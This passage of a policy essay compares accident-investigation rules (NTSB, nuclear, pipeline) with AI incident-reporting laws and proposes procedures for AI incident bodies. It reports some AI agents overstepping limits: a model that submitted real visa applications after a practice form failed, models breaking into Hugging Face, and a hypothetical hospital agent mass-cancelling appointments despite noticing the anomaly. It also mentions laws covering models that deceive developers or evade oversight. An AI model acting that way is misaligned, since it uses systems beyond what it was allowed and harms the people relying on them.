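Some evidence has since made a faulty lock less likely. In July 2026 the government told Parliament that investigators had found no abnormality in the switches' locking mechanism, IANS's *Air India Crash* (2026) reported. The module containing the switches was still being examined in Seattle. *Ahmedabad Air India crash probe in final stages* (Mohanty, 2026) reported that the AAIB has also conducted a "psychological autopsy", a reconstruction of a dead person's state of mind, usually from records and interviews. Investigators might do one to support or rule out a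 theory of deliberate action, so it is not evidence of their conclusion.

Annex 13 calls for a final report within 12 months if possible, and otherwise an interim statement on each anniversary. On the first anniversary of the Ahmedabad crash, the AAIB said its analysis was continuing and asked the press and public not to speculate (IANS, *Ahmedabad plane crash*, 2026). The appeal offered no new facts. A day earlier, The Week's *Die another day* (2026) had described continuing conspiracy theories, including allegations that outside influence had shifted blame towards the pilots.

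The AAIB then missed its October target for a draft. On 18 November 2026 the government's lawyer told the Supreme Court that the final report needed another two to three weeks (James, 2026, *Air India 171 final report due in 2-3 weeks, court told*). The early verdict on the pilots, which the unauthorised leaks supported, therefore remained untested seventeen months after the crash. It may still prove correct.

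### Leaks and the official spokesperson

The Air India 171 case supports the objection that silence encourages leaks. When officials release few facts, reporters have more reason to rely on anonymous sources, and the people with the most to gain have more reason to leak. An involved party that obeys the rule also cannot reply while other people's theories spread.

The NTSB speaks publicly about an investigation in place of the parties involved. It releases verified facts, often at daily press conferences in the first days, and leaves causes for later. In its guidance, the NTSB (2024) tells parties' press officers to meet its media contact early and regularly. It also bars them, along with lawyers and journalists, from the evening meetings where investigators share their progress, though a party's technical coordinator may brief its press officers instead. This arrangement can satisfy some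 of the demand for news, but no rule can stop a source whom nobody can identify.

Relying on one speaker is risky because that speaker can make mistakes. In August 2009 a small plane and a sightseeing helicopter collided over the Hudson River, killing nine people. The NTSB suggested in a press release that an air traffic controller had failed to warn the plane's pilot about aircraft ahead, including the helicopter. The controllers' union, a party to the investigation, objected publicly that the helicopter had not been visible on the controller's radar at that point. The NTSB removed the union as a party for speaking out and corrected its own statement.

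The union was right about the radar, but it broke the rules by saying so publicly. It could have asked for a correction in private, but the press was already blaming the controller. Tesla made a similar complaint in 2018, although its statement was much less accurate. A fairer rule would let a party demand a quick public correction of any official claim it can show to be wrong, but would not let it offer its own theory.

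### Warning people about a danger

The party rules let a company respond to a danger to its customers that it discovers during an investigation. A party can share information with its own staff to fix a safety problem, but it must tell the investigator in charge about a planned improvement before introducing it. Before warning outside users, it must send the NTSB a draft and get permission. Information it releases for public safety should be factual and neutral, and must not suggest that the NTSB thinks the problem contributed to the accident.

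An airline could therefore receive the message "inspect this switch before the next flight", but not "this switch caused the crash". The distinction is useful because people can act on a warning before anyone knows the cause. The drawback is the wait for approval, for which Part 831 sets no deadline. A day's delay might not matter for a part that wears slowly, but it could matter a great deal for faulty software on thousands of vehicles.

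Regulators can also issue warnings. The FAA grounded 171 Boeing 737-9s the day after the door plug came off, seventeen months before the NTSB reported on the cause. The Department of Transportation and others worried that the NTSB's rewrite of Part 831 would slow such action. NTSB's *Investigation Procedures* (2017) records the department's warning that needing the NTSB's approval before collecting evidence could delay or prevent "immediate corrective action". California's rail safety regulator added that delays in getting evidence had already limited its ability to act in time.

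The NTSB responded by rewriting the section on other agencies. The final text states that it doesn't limit other federal agencies' authority to investigate, although they have to coordinate with the NTSB. The exchange shows that other public agencies took the danger of delay seriously enough to complain about it, but it doesn't settle how quickly companies can warn their customers.

### When a company would rather leave

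A party can leave the investigation, as Tesla says it did. The threat of removal works only while a company values access to the investigation more than speaking publicly. Tesla could read its own car's data without the NTSB's help, and it was defending one of its best-known products. An engine maker whose engine is in an NTSB hangar would lose much more by being removed.

A company that already holds most of the evidence gains least from joining an investigation, so the rule is weakest against the companies whose statements outsiders find hardest to check. Access is also worth less near the end of an investigation, as it was for UPS and its union.

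A company that leaves an investigation no longer sees what other participants find and can't correct the draft factual report. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by NPR, warned that Tesla risked losing influence over findings about one of its main products. Leaving doesn't stop the investigation, because the NTSB can still subpoena the company's evidence. Removal from one case doesn't necessarily keep a company out of later ones, and by 2026 Tesla was again a party, to the investigation of the crash in Katy.

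The NTSB punished Boeing by cutting off its access to information while still holding it to the rules, which suggests one way to make leaving an investigation less attractive. This works only if the company still values its place in the investigation or its relationship with the NTSB. A law that required silence and fined violators would also bind companies that value neither, but in the United States it would be much harder to defend under the Constitution.

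### Families and unequal access

A manufacturer's engineers may examine a broken part while the victims' families and their experts are kept out, even though the manufacturer may later face those families in court. Its representatives sign a form certifying that they aren't there to prepare for litigation, but also acknowledging that facts they learn may eventually be used in it. In *Safety in the Skies* (2000), the RAND Corporation, a research institute, warned that parties' conflicts of interest could threaten the integrity of NTSB investigations and recommended that the NTSB make more use of independent experts.

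The usual defence of involving the parties is that the engineers who designed a part know most about how it can fail. The parties also watch one another, since an airline, for instance, has good reason to object if a manufacturer tries to hide a defect. That check fails when every party benefits from the same explanation. For example, a manufacturer, an airline and a regulator might all benefit from blaming a dead private pilot.

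US law gives families some protection. The NTSB has to brief them before it briefs the public, and it normally publishes the factual evidence before the final report. The form also stops parties from claiming in a later lawsuit that information they received through the investigation is legally privileged. These protections don't let families influence which tests investigators run. Kevin and Susan Campbell challenged the finding on United 811 by studying documents from the investigation, but they could not have asked for evidence that nobody had collected.

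These rules also create an imbalance between families and companies. Families can speak publicly because they aren't parties to the investigation, but they know less than the companies, which can share what they know only with investigators. Publishing factual records earlier would reduce this imbalance without requiring anyone to announce a cause.

The aircraft maker Textron told the NTSB that the agency's proposed rules on commercial information might hinder the free flow of information during an investigation. The NTSB answered that it releases trade secrets without the owner's consent only when it needs them to support a key finding, a safety recommendation or a probable cause. It first tries to negotiate with the owner, and gives at least 10 days' notice if they can't agree.

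### Free speech

Government limits on what a company may say about a fatal accident raise a free-speech problem. US courts don't always accept the usual defense, that no company has to become a party to the investigation, because the government can't attach whatever speech limits it likes to a benefit, even one it could have refused altogether.

The closest precedent is probably *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart*, a 1984 US Supreme Court case. A newspaper had obtained an opponent's private records through the disclosure process in a lawsuit. The Court allowed a judge to stop the newspaper from publishing them, partly because it could still publish the same facts if it got them elsewhere.

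By that reasoning, the NTSB has a strong case for stopping a party from revealing what it learned in an NTSB laboratory. It has a weaker case for stopping a company from discussing its own records or giving an opinion based on public facts. Supporters could answer that listeners will give more weight to a company's comments on public facts if it has inside access, because they will assume it knows more. No court appears to have ruled on how far the party rules may go.

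Tesla's 10 April statement about Huang would be a difficult case. The evidence came from Tesla's own car, but Tesla was a party to the investigation when it spoke publicly, and the NTSB was still checking the data. A narrower rule could have let Tesla publish the full, timestamped warning log while barring it from declaring inattention the only possible cause. That would have protected more speech and produced a less misleading account.

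### Evidence that the rules work

No study appears to have tested whether these rules reduce the number of wrong verdicts. Such a study would be hard because nobody can count the statements that companies decided not to make. Also, outside aviation, the NTSB mostly chooses to investigate serious accidents, after which lawyers would advise companies to be careful even without the rules.

One possible test would compare car crashes that the NTSB investigated with similar crashes that only NHTSA investigated, since NHTSA has no party system. Researchers could collect every public statement the companies involved made about the cause, then count how many of those statements the final findings contradicted. They would have to match the crashes by severity and press coverage, and there may be too few crashes for a precise answer.

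Experiments give the party rules some indirect support. Johnson and Seifert's participants kept relying on a stated cause even after it was retracted, so preventing a false claim should work better than correcting it. But the rules restrict only parties, and only after they have joined.

The nine automated-vehicle cases described earlier suggest that a rule that takes effect when someone signs a form will not cover many of the people who speak first. Companies issued three of the nine first verdicts, and drivers, police, firefighters and a headline writer issued the rest. The NTSB did not investigate the October 2023 Cruise crash, one of the three company cases, so its rules could have prevented at most two of the nine verdicts. Police forces can become parties, but the Tempe police chief gave her view of the Uber crash within a day.

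## Reporting law for AI incidents and procedures incident bodies could adopt

The NTSB's limits on public statements bind a company only after it joins an investigation, and most AI incidents have no such investigation. Governments have mostly passed reporting laws instead, which require a company to tell an authority when something goes wrong. Under these laws, the first account of an incident, and often the only one, comes from an involved party.

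### What companies have to report

| Rule | Who reports to whom | Deadline | What it asks about cause | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, to national market surveillance authorities | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | Whether the system led to the harm; the provider must then investigate | 2 August 2026, but in doubt |
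| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay" | Relevant information and possible fixes | August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Only a short description of the incident | January 2026 |
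| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, to the state | 72 hours, according to the governor's office when she signed it | Only a short description of the incident | January 2027 |
| NHTSA's standing order on automated vehicles | Manufacturers and operators, to NHTSA | 5 days for serious crashes | An account of the crash, without a finding on cause | 2021, last amended June 2025 |

It is unclear when Article 73 starts to apply because of the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the rules on high-risk systems were due to apply. It postponed most of the duties in Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The trade body Leaseurope gives the date for systems built into products as 2 August 2028. Article 73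 is in a different chapter, and *Reporting of Serious Incidents*, an online copy of the article, still gives the original date. But Chapter III also contains the rules that define a high-risk system, so a provider could argue that it has nothing to report until those rules apply.

The guidance on Article 73 also appears to exist only in draft. The European Commission (2025) issued the draft in September 2025, and it leaves out general-purpose models. The Commission also published a draft reporting template and took comments until 7 November.

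For general-purpose models, the EU's voluntary code of practice specifies what "without undue delay" means. A company that signs it sends a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, followed by updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. This comes closer than any other AI rule to a proper system for revising first accounts.

### When a company's own verdict decides whether it reports

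Under Article 73, a provider must report an incident once it has established a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. If somebody has died, a suspected link is enough. The provider makes this judgement itself, so a company that has privately blamed user error may conclude that it has nothing to report, and nobody outside the company could then test that verdict.

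NHTSA's order largely avoids this problem. A company has to report a serious crash if its driver-assistance system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, whatever the company thinks caused it. The company still has to report if the driver overrode the system with the accelerator, as in Katy. An AI law could copy this by requiring a report whenever an agent had permission to change the system that failed.

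California and New York base their reporting thresholds mainly on harm. Sidhu and colleagues list the four kinds of "critical safety incident" in California's SB 53. Two require a death or bodily injury, one caused by stolen model weights and the other by loss of control of a model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth requires no harm, but it covers only a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, and only if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. New York first planned a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, then adopted California's definition.

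These thresholds exclude most of the agent incidents described earlier. California officials said the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models did not qualify, according to Zaheed Kara's September 2026 policy brief for GovAI, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI did notify the EU. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the EU's rules covered this incident but may not cover future incidents.

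*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a milder case. An Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. SB 53 would probably not have required a report because nobody was harmed, but an investigator would learn a lot from an agent that substitutes a live system for a practice one.

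### Who checks the report

None of these laws guarantees an independent investigation. Article 73 requires the provider to investigate its own incident. Until it has informed the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. NHTSA can investigate a crash itself, as it did in Santa Monica, but it also regulates the vehicles. Congress separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation because of this kind of conflict.

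In November 2026 the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their incidents. It wanted to know how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The companies will still be reporting on themselves, and an open letter that Uuk describes urges the EU to build the capacity to verify what AI companies declare.

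The laws also leave companies free to announce a cause at any time. The closest they come to a limit is a clause in SB 53 that bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, which would protect most honest verdicts that turn out to be wrong.

California also exempts incident reports from its public records law. A company could therefore blame a customer in a blog post and give the state a more careful account, and outsiders could not compare the two. NHTSA publishes the crash reports it receives but warns that they may be incomplete or unverified, and companies can ask it to withhold the narrative as confidential.

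### Proposals for an AI investigation board

On 8 September, *'Urgency Is Real'* (Common Dreams, 2026) reported that experts were calling for a new federal agency to investigate AI incidents. Ten days later, GovAI recommended that governments require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, including those during training, testing and internal use. In November, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on a proposal in Congress. The article appeared two days after the Homeland Security Secretary blamed AI for a run of outages that nobody had yet investigated.

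The United States tried something similar with the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Department of Homeland Security set up in 2022. The board examined major computer intrusions, including the 2023 theft of US officials' emails from Microsoft's cloud. In September 2023 Microsoft published a probable explanation of how the attackers obtained a crucial key. It told the board that November that the explanation was inaccurate, but didn't correct its post until March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about it. The board reported the following month that Microsoft still didn't know how the attackers had got the key.

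That is good evidence that a board can overturn an early verdict, since the public would probably have kept believing Microsoft's first explanation otherwise. But the board could not compel evidence, some of its members worked for technology companies, and the department dismissed all its members in January 2025. A successor would need subpoena power and a legal basis that a new administration can't quickly remove.

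Other US proposals concentrate on reporting. PYMNTS describes a bill by Representative Nathaniel Moran that would give AI companies seven days to notify the Commerce Department of certain dangerous incidents, including attempts by a model to evade human oversight. A draft House bill (Semafor, *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*) and the FRONTIER Act (LessWrong, *Congress moves at tech pace*) are broader, combining incident reporting with independent audits and limits on state AI laws. Audits check a company's general practices and don't establish what caused a particular failure. None of these bills appears to have become law by early December 2026.

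The White House has moved faster, though with less detail. Its AI task force said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process, Hoefer reports. Three federal agencies then published voluntary practices for handling incidents. But reports that go only to officials won't correct a public verdict.

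Insurers might investigate AI incidents before Congress does. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) suggest that insurers require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim. The insurer would be an outsider with a reason to examine the evidence carefully, but it would also have a stake in the findings, because the cause of a loss can determine whether the policy covers it.

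### Nuclear notices that stay public

Two older American reporting systems handle initial accounts that later change. Nuclear operators must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), often within hours, of events that might affect safety, and the NRC publishes the notices. If an operator withdraws a notice, the NRC leaves the original text in place, adds the operator's dated reasons below it and puts a banner at the top announcing the retraction.

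NRC's *Event Notification Report for June 06, 2018* (2018) contains two examples of retracted notices. In April 2018 the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee reported that its limits on gas in emergency cooling pipes might be too lax. It retracted the notice in June after further analysis found that the systems would have worked throughout the previous three years. A uranium enrichment plant in New Mexico reported that a truck carrying too much fuel had come too close to its cylinders. It retracted the notice five weeks later after calculating that, even with the truck there, a fire would not have breached them.

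A retraction therefore means that an event no longer meets the test for reporting, though it may have happened exactly as described. TMIA, a group that monitors the Three Mile Island plant, describes a confusing example in *Valve malfunction called "event," then not called "event"*. In October 2009 the plant reported that three relief valves had not opened at the right pressure, and assumed that six had been faulty. Its retraction in December raised the number of faulty valves to seven of 18. The operator withdrew the notice because an analysis found that the reactor could still have shed its heat, and said it would report the faulty valves under a different rule.

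Counting retracted notices as false alarms would badly misrepresent this case, so an AI incident body should use separate labels for "no longer reportable" and "the first account was wrong".

The same 2018 page shows a cause changing without a retraction. A 17-year-old at a Philadelphia hospital was receiving radioactive iodine for brain cancer when some of it leaked onto his skin and burned him. The first notice, four days later, suggested a faulty connection line on the pump. By July the possible causes also included poor training and human error. In August the notice attributed the leak to a failed connector and to badly coordinated and incomplete procedures. A final update in October corrected the estimated dose and withdrew an earlier statement that staff had cleaned the patient's thigh when they found the contamination.

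That is a redistribution of blame under the definitions used here, and a reader can follow all of it on one page. The weakness is that the accounts come from the operators and the hospital. The NRC publishes an operator's reasons for a retraction, but the notices don't show whether anyone at the NRC checked the analysis behind those reasons.

### Pipeline reports in stages

As of August 2026, eCFR's *Annual, Accident, and Safety-Related Condition Reporting* sets a fixed timetable for operators of US oil pipelines. They must report a serious accident by telephone within an hour of confirming it, then revise or confirm that notice within 48 hours. They must also file a written report within 30 days and a supplemental report within 30 days of any later change. The telephone notice must include significant facts relevant to the cause, but they don't have to name a cause.

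Operators send the written form to the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA) and mark it as an original, supplemental or final report. They enter an "apparent cause" and what they based it on, such as an on-site inspection or laboratory tests of the metal. If they tick the box marking the cause as "tentative or suspected", they must file again.

PHMSA's *Accident Report* (2025) shows the form in use. On 8 April 2025, the Keystone pipeline ruptured in North Dakota and spilled an estimated 3,500 barrels of crude oil. The operator, South Bow, filed its original report 29 days later and revised it on 15 October. The revised report still contains the April paragraph about the alarm and the shutdown, followed by a paragraph dated 15 October that describes a rupture along the pipe's lengthwise weld and names the pipe's manufacturer. South Bow attributed the failure to a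 manufacturing problem, citing metallurgical tests and a root cause analysis, both ordered by the regulator.

An AI incident body could copy most of this, but should change two things. First, the revised form keeps the old narrative but shows only the latest answers in the cause boxes, so a reader can't tell what South Bow first ticked. Second, the form allows only one apparent cause and puts contributing factors in a separate part. South Bow left that part blank, although it had ticked fatigue from changes in pressure elsewhere on the form. This kind of fatigue depends on how the operator runs the pipe as well as how the pipe was made.

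Operators don't always update their reports unprompted either. In a 2013 notice, PHMSA asked for supplemental reports to improve the quality of its data.

### A first notice confined to facts

The simplest reform is to leave the cause out of the first notice. A company would fill in a fixed list: what the system did, when, what it had permission to do, who or what was harmed, and whether the system is still running. This would take little effort, and it is based on one of the better-supported findings in this field, that people keep relying on a false explanation after it has been corrected.

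The list has to be fixed in advance because a company can mislead people with true facts. A form with a field for everything the robotaxi did up to its final stop would have forced Cruise to mention the dragging or lie.

Critics can fairly object that a factual notice from a company doesn't stop other people from speculating about blame, as they did after the Air India crash. But it does keep the company, which knows the most about the incident, from starting the speculation, and it would give reporters something accurate to print.

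### Stated confidence and evidence seen

When a company or an official names a cause, an incident body could ask them for a rough probability that it is correct and a list of the evidence they have and haven't examined.

Numerical probabilities help because people interpret words like "likely" very differently. In a 2009 study, David Budescu and colleagues gave people sentences from international climate reports in which "very likely" meant more than 90%. Readers typically took it to mean a much lower probability, but came closer to the intended meaning when the number appeared beside the words. Numbers also let people hold a company accountable over time, since about forty of every fifty statements it makes at 80% confidence should prove correct.

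Headline writers may drop the percentage, as they dropped most of the Tempe police chief's hedges. They are less likely to drop the list of evidence, because it contains news. A reporter can quote "The developer has not seen the customer's settings", and an investigator can learn from it what to request next. Company lawyers will object more strongly than reporters, since a published "60%" could be cited in a lawsuit.

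### Agreements on public statements

An investigator could copy the NTSB's practice of giving companies access to an investigation if they agree not to comment on it publicly. However, this gives the investigator little leverage over an AI developer that already has its own logs, just as it gave the NTSB little leverage over Tesla.

It would work better for incidents that cross company boundaries, which agents now cause fairly often. After the Medicare portal breach, OpenAI and the Australian government each needed the other's records, so access would have been useful to both. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic shared their evidence, and their account is the most careful of any agent incident so far.

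The agreement needs an exception for urgent warnings, because a flaw in an AI product can reach every customer at once. The NTSB's rules require a company to wait for approval. Under this exception, the company could send the warning immediately and copy it to the investigator, provided that the warning contains only instructions. For example, the company could tell customers to turn off bulk deletion today, but not that they had set their permissions too wide.

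The main objection is the same as for the NTSB's rules: ministers and newspapers won't sign.

### Preserved logs

All the other procedures depend on evidence that companies routinely delete. A first notice of an incident could require the developer, the customer and the suppliers of connected tools to keep their logs, permissions, instructions and the exact model version for a year. GovAI recommends that regulators specify which data developers must preserve. The EU's ban on altering a system before informing the authorities is a first step.

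The loss of privacy from keeping an agent's logs is a bigger concern than the cost of storing them. The logs can contain patients' names or a company's contracts, and Sidhu and colleagues note that removing names doesn't always prevent someone from identifying the person in a record. Ezell and colleagues address part of this problem by separating the information that goes into an incident report from the information a company keeps and gives to investigators on request. The public report can then be short and leave out the sensitive material.

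Sidhu and colleagues also warn that current agents' memory systems may not record enough to trace a failure, so a company could preserve every record it has and still be unable to explain what happened.

### Separation from liability

People will report more candidly if the report can't be used against them. In aviation, pilots and controllers send confidential accounts of their own mistakes to the long-running Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs it, and the FAA generally waives penalties for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. Trout and colleagues want a similar voluntary, anonymised database for AI, and GovAI suggests trial schemes that protect companies which report early and candidly.

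act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that, under the European Commission's template for general-purpose models, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This doesn't stop a claimant from using the facts in the report.

Keeping too much incident material out of court would harm the people an incident has injured. Lawsuits exposed the faults in Horizon and recovered the missing Tesla data in the Key Largo case, which official inquiries had not done. A sensible compromise would keep an investigator's conclusions and a company's voluntary analysis out of court but leave the original logs available to both sides. Companies would get less protection than they want, and they couldn't withhold a log by attaching it to a safety report.

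### Investigating a random sample

Serious incidents deserve investigation for their own sake, but investigating only those would give a biased estimate of how often early verdicts are wrong in general. To estimate that rate, an incident body has to draw cases at random from a list of early verdicts and investigate each one.

The number it needs is smaller than people might expect. For a rate *p* and a margin of error *E*, the usual formula is

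*n* = *z*² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *E*²,

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Nobody knows *p* in advance, so the safe choice is 0.5, which gives the largest sample. For a margin of ten percentage points,

*n* = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1² = 3.8416 × 0.25 / 0.01 ≈ 96.

About 96 investigations would therefore be enough, however long the list is. If the list has only 1,000 verdicts, a standard correction lowers the number to 88. Halving the margin of error to five points would raise the original 96 to about 384.

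Those 96 cases give one overall rate. If they are split equally among verdicts blaming the user, the model, the permissions and an outside attacker, each group has 24 cases and a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. A body that wanted to know whether "user error" verdicts are less reliable than "AI error" verdicts would need a much larger sample.

Unfinished investigations, like cases that were never investigated, widen the range of possible reversal rates. If investigators complete 80 of the 96 cases and reverse 20 of those verdicts, the reversal rate for the full sample is between 21% and 38%, before allowing for sampling error. This is a strong argument for giving investigators subpoena power, since the companies that refuse to cooperate may have the most to hide.

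If each case takes one person six weeks, 96 investigations would occupy about twelve people for a year. A body could also investigate every fatal incident so that serious cases don't have to wait, as long as it calculates the rate only from the randomly drawn cases.

### Corrections attached to the original entry

A correction on a separate page reaches few of the people who read the first account. An incident body could give each incident one permanent page, with the current finding at the top and every earlier version below it, dated and unedited. Database editors could do this now for little more than the cost of the software. This matters most for entries written by AI, where the database could regenerate the summary whenever a newer article arrives and mark what has changed.

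The nuclear notices suggest that operators can tolerate a public record of their mistakes, but these operators have little choice because they need a licence to run a reactor. The Microsoft case shows what a company may do when no one requires it to correct a post.

Leaving a false verdict on an incident's page can also spread it. The risk is greatest for individuals, since an engineer whom investigators have cleared would still be named beside the word "negligence". The page should identify people by role and, as the warehouse-fire experiment suggests, give the corrected cause before the one it replaced.

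### A public record of early verdicts

Finally, incident bodies could keep a table of who blamed whom. Each row would record one verdict's date, speaker and exact words, the evidence the speaker had, and whether a later finding reversed, redistributed or confirmed the blame. Two people should score each row separately and publish how often they disagreed, because readers can easily differ on whether a finding confirmed the blame or redistributed it.

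No one has tested whether such a record would make speakers more careful. Researchers could at least draw a random sample from it, and a few part-time editors could maintain it.

For years, most rows in the record would be marked "untested". A company could then boast that nobody had ever overturned one of its statements, so the record should show the untested share next to every speaker's total. Some companies would respond by saying only that they are investigating, which may be the best statement they could make in the first few days.

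### Three notices for one failure

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to tidy its outpatient bookings, and one Sunday the agent cancels far too many. An incident body using these procedures might publish the following notices on a single page.

> **24 hours.** Between 01:10 and 01:26 on Sunday, an AI agent cancelled about 1,140 outpatient appointments. It had permission to cancel bookings without approval. Staff suspended it at 06:40 and are contacting patients, starting with those due for cancer treatment. We do not yet know whether anyone has been harmed. The hospital, the agent's developer and the supplier of the booking software have agreed to preserve their records. Other hospitals should require a person to approve bulk cancellations by any AI agent until further notice. The cause is under investigation.

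> **15 days.** The agent cancelled 1,163 appointments. This corrects our first count, which missed one clinic. Eleven patients received treatment late. We tentatively suspect, with about 60% confidence, that the agent misread an instruction to cancel inactive bookings. We have seen the agent's session log and the hospital's instructions, but not the supplier's list of changes to the booking software.

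> **Final report (six months).** *The suspected cause in our 15-day notice was wrong.* The agent read its instruction correctly. Four days before the incident, the supplier had extended the label "inactive" to bookings that patients had not yet confirmed, without telling the hospital. In January the hospital had removed a limit of 50 cancellations a night to clear a backlog. The agent noted that the total was about twenty times higher than usual and carried on. We tested the agent 40 times with each definition of "inactive". It never cancelled more than 70 bookings with the old definition, but cancelled more than 1,000 in 37 of the runs with the new one.

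Meanwhile, other people have been talking. The public record for the incident might look like this:

| Day | Speaker | Verdict | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Hospital's chief executive, on local radio | "The AI went rogue" | Redistribution: the agent ignored a warning sign, but the supplier and the hospital also contributed |
| 3 | Booking software supplier | The hospital removed a safety limit | Redistribution: true, but so did the supplier's own change |
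| 15 | Incident body | The agent probably misread its instruction | Reversal: it read the instruction correctly |

The incident body was the most careful of the three, but it had the only outright reversal. It had more ways to be wrong, as the Indiana police did when they named a particular mistake. A scorer who considered only who was to blame would count this case as a redistribution too, because the agent was still partly at fault.

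Leaving the cause blank at 15 days would have avoided the error, but other hospitals would then have had no reason to check the wording of their own instructions, and the supplier would have had less warning that investigators wanted its list of changes. A body could instead tell the regulator and the parties the suspected cause at 15 days, and tell the public only when somebody outside the investigation needs it to prevent another failure.
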